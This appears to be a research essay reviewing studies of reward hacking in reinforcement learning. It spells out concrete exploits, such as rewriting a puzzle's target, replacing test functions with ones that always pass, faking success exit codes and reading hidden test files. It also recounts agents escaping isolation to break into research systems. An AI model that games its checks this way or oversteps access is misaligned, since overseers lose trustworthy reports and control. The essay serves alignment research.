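The original cheat was to change the target. In one example, the model had to reach 57 using 6, 83, 96 and 10. After several sums failed, it submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 and changed the target in the file to 175. Until the last edit, the response looks like an ordinary failed attempt. About 7% of this model's hacks also changed the given numbers.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's hacks, instead replaced the checking function with one that always returned True. With ordinary sampling, only about four in 10,000 of its hacks changed the target. When it always chose the most likely token, none did.

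Neither model used the loophole that the other exploited, although both exploits required only a small edit. The larger model's exploit matched its examples, and the smaller model's differed only slightly from a failed answer.

Once a model had learned one exploit, it earned full reward whenever it cheated, so it had little to gain from the other. Loopholes go unused for the same reason when honest work earns as much reward as cheating. A model's starting propensity for each exploit therefore mostly affects which one it learns first.

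### A seeded model that kept solving the puzzles

Llama3.1-8B is the hardest case for the account to explain. It had the same examples and the same reinforcement learning as the two models that ended up cheating on nearly every puzzle. The researchers also fine-tuned all three by the same method, which updates a small set of added weights. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in its earlier training may explain why it behaved differently.

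This result could mean that fine-tuning barely raised the model's propensity to hack, so the model never produced enough hacks to reinforce. It could also mean that the model cheated at first about as often as the Qwen models did, and that propensity therefore doesn't determine what training finds. The starting rates that Khalifa and colleagues report are all close to zero, but rates of 1% and 0.01% would both look close to zero and lead to very different predictions.

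The dose experiment did not include this model. The smaller Llama model reached 80% with 5% hacks, so the Llama family is not immune, and the same dose might have worked on the larger model. Whether or not it would have, the result shows that seeding a few examples of an exploit does not guarantee that training will find it. The result is compatible with the claim that an exploit must be near current behaviour.

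### Twenty-six kinds of exploit with hints

EleutherAI built a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own faulty checker. The easiest exploit required only a particular string in a comment. In one of the hardest, the checker computed the expected outputs from the same inputs it passed to the submitted program, so the program could change those inputs to ones with known answers. Every problem description contained hints about the exploit, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages.

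They trained mainly Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and tracked exploitation by also scoring each program with a secure checker. The gap between the faulty and secure checkers' scores grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Even that gap overstates the exploitation, because many of the programs behind it were honest attempts with bugs that the faulty tests missed. Exploitation became common only when the models were prompted to look for exploits.

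The models could exploit the problems when asked, so lack of ability explains at most why the harder exploits went unused. Run length is a more serious alternative explanation, because EleutherAI had limited computing power and concluded only that exploitation would not reach high rates in any run it could carry out. Honest work was also earning more and more reward, which reduces an exploit's advantage.

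The number of exploits may have mattered too. If the 26 kinds were equally common, each worked on only about 29 problems, so a model that tried one at random would earn the reward about once in 26 attempts. By contrast, Qwen3-4B learned in about 100 steps to replace its test function, a single loophole that worked on all 992 problems. A model facing 26 loopholes might need to learn each one separately, unless learning one makes it more likely to use the others.

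EleutherAI tested for such carry-over by fine-tuning four models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit, then evaluating them on the other 13 kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, but Qwen3's rate fell below 5%. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3's weak carry-over explains the slow learning.

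Khalifa and colleagues provide some independent support. After learning to cheat at the arithmetic puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, and Qwen3-8B cheated in 17%.

### Knowing about an exploit without using it

Seeding with examples teaches a model both that an exploit exists and how to produce it. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to teach mainly that the exploits exist. They generated about 70,000 artificial news articles, papers and blog posts describing three ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program with a success code before the tests ran. They then trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on them.

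When asked general questions about reward hacking, the trained models mentioned the three exploits in 25% to 30% of answers, compared with at most 7% for the original models. But on programming problems without hints, the trained models used the exploits extremely rarely, and the original models never did.

After seeing documents that described the exploits, both Olmo models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning in each of two runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did. When the prompt described the exploits, all four models learned to cheat, even though it also included an instruction not to. The GPT-OSS models were therefore able to cheat, but didn't when they had only the documents. The KL penalty can't explain this, because the researchers had set it to zero in those runs.

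The problems were hard enough that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. Honest solutions were therefore unlikely to earn as much reward as cheating, although GPT-OSS may have solved more. A low propensity to cheat fits the results better, especially since the researchers had to encourage exploration before the document-trained models learned to cheat. They did this partly by sampling more rollouts per problem, which makes a rare exploit more likely to appear in a group.

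In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained the 120-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS on a varied set of programming tasks without documents or hints, and it found its first exploits fairly easily. They used no KL penalty and ordered the tasks to encourage exploration. The same model can evidently leave a loophole unused in one setup and find similar ones in another, so a single negative result is weak evidence that it resists cheating in general.

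Their other model, Kimi K2.5, cheated on several kinds of task but never on one set of software repairs, where GPT-OSS learned to change the test framework's settings so that it skipped every test. Kimi was capable of similar tricks, since on another task it once took several steps to read hidden test files. Yudelson and Ivanov mention that Kimi was less likely to cheat at the start, which would fit the account. But they also had more trouble finding good training settings for it, so the comparison is weak.

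In Yudelson and Ivanov's artificial programming tasks, both models found an exploit that worked on every task but made little use of it. The tests varied from task to task, and no ordinary exploit worked on all of them. But every test reported success through a program's exit code, so a model could pass any of them by replacing programs such as bash with a dummy that always reported success. The models still relied mostly on narrower exploits, such as overwriting the test data or storing the expected outputs. Yudelson and Ivanov think the broader exploit might have become dominant in a longer run. This is another case where the policy did not prefer the exploit that worked most widely, at least in the time available.

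### Rediscovering loopholes in real regulations

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) took 32 sets of rules, covering subjects such as insider trading, bankruptcy and airline tickets, and reopened known loopholes by removing amendments that had closed them. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model then wrote plans for scoring well under the old rules. A second language model translated each plan into actions and calculated the score.

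Each run had ten rounds of six plans. After every round, the software wrote a rule against each successful exploit and added it to the prompt, which forced the model to look for others. The instructions never mentioned loopholes. The table shows the percentage of removed amendments whose matching exploit each method found, for the real rules and for two rule sets in which the researchers planted loopholes.

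| Method, with the same number of plans | Real rules | Invented rules in realistic settings | The same invented rules in fictional worlds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |
| Sampling the untrained model | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Untrained model with the added rules in its prompt | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Evolutionary search over plans | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |

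If each environment had ten amendments, which would fit the figures for the real rules, reinforcement learning found 196 of 320 exploits and missed 124. Sampling the untrained model 60 times would have found 172. Most of the exploits that training found were therefore probably easy to reach from the start, which supports the local-search account. The model may have read about some of these loopholes, since they came from news reports, forums and policy documents.

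It is unclear whether the missed exploits were more remote. Liu and colleagues do not analyse them by number of steps, and their results by subject don't resolve this. In one comparison, the model found 90% of the bankruptcy exploits and 40% of the insider-trading exploits, but nothing indicates that the insider-trading exploits took more steps.

The setup is also a poor way to measure the effect of the number of steps in an exploit. The model writes a whole plan at once and the simulator carries it out, so a scheme with five moves may need only a slightly longer paragraph than a scheme with one. A single plan for cheap air travel matched nine of the ten relevant amendments by combining several tricks. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* provides better evidence, since each extra hop in its hints delayed exploitation.

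Some of the apparent misses may be matches that the automatic judge failed to detect. Human annotators checked 100 pairs of strategies and amendments and found four such matches. In one, the strategy relied on a fleet of nineteen-seat aircraft, and the amendment had closed an exemption for aircraft with fewer than thirty seats.

Sixty plans is also a very short run. When the researchers extended five of the runs to 100 rounds, the model recovered 70% or 80% of the exploits in four of them, but only 30% in the fifth, which involved the salary cap in professional basketball. More training evidently didn't make every loophole accessible. The salary-cap exploits may have been remote, too difficult for the model, or worth too little under the simulator's scoring, and the results don't show which.

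The KL penalty is easier to dismiss as an explanation, because the main runs had none. Adding a penalty in three environments left the average share of exploits found between 67% and 73%, compared with 70% without it. Changing how varied the plans were had a larger effect. The share fell to 57% when the model sampled more predictable text and rose to 80% when it sampled more varied text. Three environments provide only modest evidence, but the results are consistent with the policy having rarely written down the exploits that were missed.

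### An exploit that the policy tried constantly

Krueger and colleagues show that a loophole can also go unused when the policy samples the exploit all the time. Their learner plays a repeated game where it can cooperate or defect. Cooperating subtracts half a point from the current round and adds one point to the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5.

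The researchers wanted the learner to consider only the current round, so cooperation counts as the exploit here. They chose this goal because a system that ignores the future has no reason to change its surroundings for later gain. For example, a news recommender could improve its predictions by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, but the benefit would come only later.

The policy's only parameter is its probability of defecting, and it typically starts out cooperating in a quarter to three quarters of rounds. When trained with REINFORCE, a basic method that here credited each action only with its immediate reward, the policy almost never ended up cooperating. None of the four rival explanations applies, because the policy can easily cooperate, cooperation earns more reward over time, the method doesn't penalize moving away from the starting policy, and further training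 only makes cooperation rarer.

Cooperation goes unused because the extra point arrives one round later, too late for the update to credit the action that earned it. Training therefore reinforces an exploit only if the model is likely to try it, the checker accepts it, and the reward is credited to the behaviour that produced it. Suppose the working-days folder kept its files between rollouts, so that one rollout could leave the ten answers for the next. GRPO would reward the later rollout for using the answers, but would give the earlier one no credit for leaving them.

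Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Many learners now cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent copying. The rewards had not changed, but a learner that regularly cooperates collects the points from its own earlier cooperation, so it scores well and gets copied.

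Q-learning, which estimates the average immediate reward of each action, produced mostly cooperative behaviour in 10 of 30 runs. The learner usually repeated its previous action, so its cooperative rounds tended to follow other cooperative rounds and benefit from their extra point, which made cooperation look more rewarding in the current round than it was. Without a specially chosen starting state and one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting, the learner always defected.

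Most of the cooperation disappeared when each learner was moved to a different copy of the game after every round, so that another learner received the benefit. Cooperation stopped completely in the Q-learning runs and fell close to its original level in most of the population runs.

In a simulated news service, population-based training made recommendations more accurate, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. The faster change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker ones could not benefit from it. Moving the recommenders between copies of the service did not help in this simulation, possibly because the copies had diverged so much that each needed different recommendations.

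## Whether reasoning models can skip the intermediate steps

Much of the evidence so far comes from small models, and the model that learned to replace its test function had its step-by-step reasoning turned off. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often thousands of words long, before and between its actions. Suppose such a model can't get the last three pairs of dates right in the working-days folder. It might reason that the training software reads the score from a file, that the script writes this file when it finishes, and that a later command could change the number. It could then work out all three moves from this one idea, without any reward for finding the file. This seems to refute the claim that an exploit with many steps needs some reward along the way.

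### Two searches

The objection conflates two searches. Within a rollout, the model tries an approach, reads the result and tries another, without any change to its parameters. Across updates, training compares finished rollouts and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Only training's search depends on partial credit, since the model's search uses other feedback, such as error messages and file listings. For example, a file called "score" can guide the model's next step even though finding it brings no reward.

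An exploit's propensity is therefore the probability that the model forms the plan, multiplied by the probability that it carries the plan out. A policy that takes each of 20 actions half the time almost never completes them all. But if the model plans a 20-action exploit in 5% of rollouts and gets each action right 99% of the time, it completes the exploit in 4.1% of them. A training step of 256 rollouts would contain about ten completed exploits. Training can reinforce these directly, without intermediate steps, so the exploit is as close as a one-action exploit with the same propensity.

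The local-search account still technically holds, because training strengthens only behavior that the policy samples. But more exploits count as nearby as the model's knowledge and skill grow. To avoid the circularity of calling an exploit nearby because training found it, researchers have to measure, before training begins, how often the model forms and completes plans to use it.

Long plans also have to be reliable, because an exploit spreads only if it earns the reward more often than the policy's other rollouts do. If each action succeeds 90% of the time, the 20-action plan succeeds in only 12% of attempts. Training would make this plan rarer on tasks that the policy otherwise solves half the time, but more common on tasks that it otherwise never solves. Long, planned exploits should therefore become common mainly on tasks that the model can't do honestly.

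### Exploit rates before and after reasoning training

If reasoning helps a model find exploits it would otherwise miss, reinforcement learning that teaches reasoning should lead to more exploits, even on unfamiliar tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested this in eight settings. In one, the model has to complete several tasks, but the file that should describe one of them is empty. A script checks only that every task has an answer in the right format, so the model can pass by inventing a summary of an article that doesn't exist. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales.

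The researchers compared four open-weight models with versions given further reasoning training. All four trained versions exploited the settings more often, with relative increases between 32% and 170%. The smallest increase came from an OLMo model whose starting version had already learned from other models' reasoning. On average, exploit rates rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others.

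These results fit the objection, but the experiments don't test long plans. Most of the exploits take only one or a few actions, and the researchers deliberately included some that require little skill. Some original models struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues can't tell how much of the exploitation comes from exploits that earned rewards in training and how much from a general style of reasoning.

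They also varied how much six models could reason, which changes the search within a rollout but not the model. All six exploited more at high effort than at low effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. But every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced exploitation, and the two Claude models exploited most, or tied for most, with no reasoning. Extra reasoning evidently lets a model reconsider an exploit as well as find one.

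Thaman (2026) used longer tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. Thirteen models worked as agents that could run commands and edit files. They were given four families of six-step tasks, such as analysing logs and speeding up a program. The main comparison was between two models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training was mainly supervised, exploited 0.6% of the tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned through reinforcement learning, exploited 13.9%. R1-Zero's rate was between 12.1% and 15.8% in every family.

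Thaman calls this comparison observational, because the two models differ in all their later training. The size of the effect also varies between benchmarks. In tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, the exploit rate rose by only 56% from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1, a different reasoning model built on the same base.

Thaman also joined tasks into chains, in which each task needed the results of the one before. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks and somewhat more common in chains of three or four. The rate jumped to an average of 8.1% at five tasks, then levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step being the first whose result the agent can't check for itself. But the sample is small. Each of the 13 models was tested on five chains of each length, so 8.1% is about five exploited chains.

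These lengths also measure the honest work, not the exploit. One log task takes about eight tool calls to do honestly, but OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two calls. The two most common kinds of exploit were skipping or faking intermediate work and reading leaked information. Together they made up 55% of the total, and both shorten the task. In harder versions of the tasks, successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and all 13 models exploited more often, with R1-Zero's exploit rate rising to 22.3%. The benchmark is good evidence that models take shortcuts when honest work gets longer, but it doesn't show that they plan long exploits.

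### Accidental exploits before deliberate ones

The objection also assumes that models reach exploits by planning them. Where Thaman could read the models' reasoning, the models explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, usually by saying that the shortcut was efficient. But those models had finished training, and their first exploits during training may have looked different.

EleutherAI's study, which tried to estimate very rare exploit rates, looked at an earlier stage. The table shows how often the reasoning before a successful exploit contained no words such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass".

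| Checkpoint | Exploits examined | Share with no such word | Median position of the first such word in the reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 98.9% of the way through |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74.0% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41.0% |

The early checkpoints produced mostly accidental exploits, which later gave way to deliberate ones. More complicated exploits also tended to appear later, and four kinds first appeared at checkpoint 25 or later. The local-search account predicts this order, since it holds that the policy finds an exploit by accident before it learns to pursue one deliberately.

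However, the study used supervised fine-tuning, so the model imitated exploits rather than finding them through rewards. The word search can also miss deliberate exploits. For example, a typical justification in Thaman's benchmark, that reading the leaked file would be more efficient, contains none of the three words.

### Learning what the checker accepts

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) found a similar order under reinforcement learning. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with GRPO on about 3,200 programming problems. The reward was the share of tests passed, and the test software had three loopholes. One let a program return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. The prompts mentioned neither the tests nor the loopholes.

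At regular intervals, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each one solved its problem, whether it would pass the tests, and how it might pass without being correct. Two other language models scored the replies. The model passed the researchers' threshold for judging correctness at about step 27, for predicting whether programs would pass the tests at step 47, and for explaining exploits at step 103. Sustained cheating began only at about step 164.

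The model's explanations changed too. At step 40, it returned the special object and reasoned that the object would equal the target, as if that solved the problem. By step 140, it wrote that the object did not solve the problem but that the tests would accept it. When the researchers gave it known exploits, the share of its reasoning that treated them as correct solutions fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200.

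This suggests that an intermediate step can be a skill rather than a move in the exploit. Judging whether a program is correct and predicting what a test will accept both help with honest programming, so rewarding honest work can strengthen both skills. A policy might therefore learn the skills it needs to plan an exploit without being rewarded for any of the exploit's individual moves. To predict which exploits a reasoning model will find, researchers would need to consider which skills training rewards as well as which moves.

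Scores on these skills also help forecast cheating. Checkpoints that cheated in under 5% of rollouts but scored high on all three skills reached an average cheating rate of 37% within 20 steps. Checkpoints that already cheated in 15% to 30% of rollouts but had low scores reached only 25%.

At step 180, Beigi and colleagues made separate copies of the model and closed two of the three loopholes for each. Within 60 steps, each copy was exploiting the remaining loophole in 49% to 61% of rollouts. For another copy, they replaced the reward with a much more complete set of tests, and cheating fell from 40% to 3%. When they restored the faulty reward, cheating returned to 25% in only 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. A policy that has learned to reason about a checker can evidently change exploits quickly. But all three exploits are short, and the model may already have been using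 each of them occasionally, so the experiment doesn't show that it can reach a remote exploit.

### When a model thinks about its grader

A model can apparently come to reason about its graders more often even when few exploits earn a reward. In March 2026, OpenAI described part of the reinforcement learning behind o3, during which the model wrote more and more about hidden tests, monitoring and what its graders would reward, while successful reward hacking in training stayed very low. Longer reasoning did not explain the change, because in one test such remarks became more common while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant.

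Reasoning about what a hidden test will check can help a model solve a task honestly, so ordinary rewards may have strengthened the habit. But in a large run, even a very low rate of exploitation can produce many rewarded exploits, and a few hundred were enough for exploitation to increase sharply in much smaller models.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether such thoughts affect behaviour. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on artificial documents. In one copy's documents, graders reward a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the two copies then differ, each writing code in the style it believes graders reward, the model is following the grader over the other authority. This difference tended to grow between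 early and late checkpoints of o3's training.

A model like this could adopt an exploit it had never been rewarded for, only because it had read that graders reward it. Højmark and colleagues distinguish this from a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, which requires no thought about rewards. The habit fits the local-search account easily. The more general tendency is harder for that account to explain, because the model's beliefs can make many different exploits reachable at once. In this experiment, however, the model already knew how to write in both styles, so it did not have to find a distant behaviour.

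### The Hugging Face incident

The best-known case of a long exploit by reasoning models happened in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which agents had to break into specially prepared software and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet, but they got around these restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model was responsible for most of this activity.

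OpenAI at first reported that the models had done this to obtain the test's solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software service, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a shortcut to the required data, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. It did not, so the attack did not improve their score.

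This was a test, so there were no training updates between the agents' attempts. The agents developed the attack through their own search, over several days and many moves, none of which earned a reward. Agents were more likely to join the exchange of messages if they could reason for longer or had very hard tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. This fits the prediction that long exploits appear where honest work earns no reward.

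The messages also let agents pool their searches. Suppose an exploit needs three discoveries, and each agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of making each one. An agent working alone makes all three about once in a billion attempts. If 1,200 agents share every discovery, there is a 70% chance that at least one of them makes the first, and about a 34% chance that the group makes all three. Sharing saves as much effort as partial credit does, even though the separate discoveries earn no reward.

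Earlier rewards in training could still have made such exploits more likely. In its technical report, OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Another agent gave itself extra permissions on its computer to complete a task that the normal interface didn't allow, and also earned a reward. Over the same training run, agents probed systems outside their tasks more and more often.

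Communication between the models developed in a similar way. OpenAI had trained them to work together through an official tool, and it thinks they generalised from this to leaving notes for one another elsewhere. Training then reinforced the habit. In May, agents in training runs were already leaving messages in the same software service that they used in July, and one had used somebody else's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file.

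The main parts of the attack had therefore already appeared in training, and some of them had earned rewards. As with the digital organisms that evolved EQU, rewards for simpler abilities may have made a complex behaviour easier to reach. But the agents combined these parts themselves, during the test. OpenAI says only that the reinforced probing may have contributed, and it looked for these patterns after it knew the outcome. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. A convincing test would be to repeat the training without those rewards and check whether the agents still behaved this way.

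### What remains out of reach

A model that can plan a long exploit may still rarely try it. OpenAI found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to break into outside systems in such tests when they ran with the instructions and software used in its public products. The models' abilities were the same, but the exploit was much further from what they normally did in that setting.

Training on a model's own rollouts tends to preserve such differences. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three environments with exploitable rewards. They found that a model's own response habits buffer it against harmful exploits, and that training on outputs from other sources bypasses this buffer. Greater size protected models in some environments but led to more harmful exploitation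 in others. On this account, therefore, exploits can't be predicted from ability alone. If a model forms a plan in only one rollout in a billion, a run of ten million rollouts will almost certainly never reinforce it, even if the model could carry it out well.

Reasoning also can't find a loophole that leaves no evidence. Suppose the working-days checker runs on a separate computer that the model can't reach, and some forgotten code gives full marks to any program containing a particular string of 20 random letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such strings, and nothing in the folder indicates which one is correct. The exploit takes a single action and always works, but neither the model nor the training process would find it by searching. If the checker instead gave a little credit for each correct letter, they could find the string in at most 520 attempts by trying every letter in every position.
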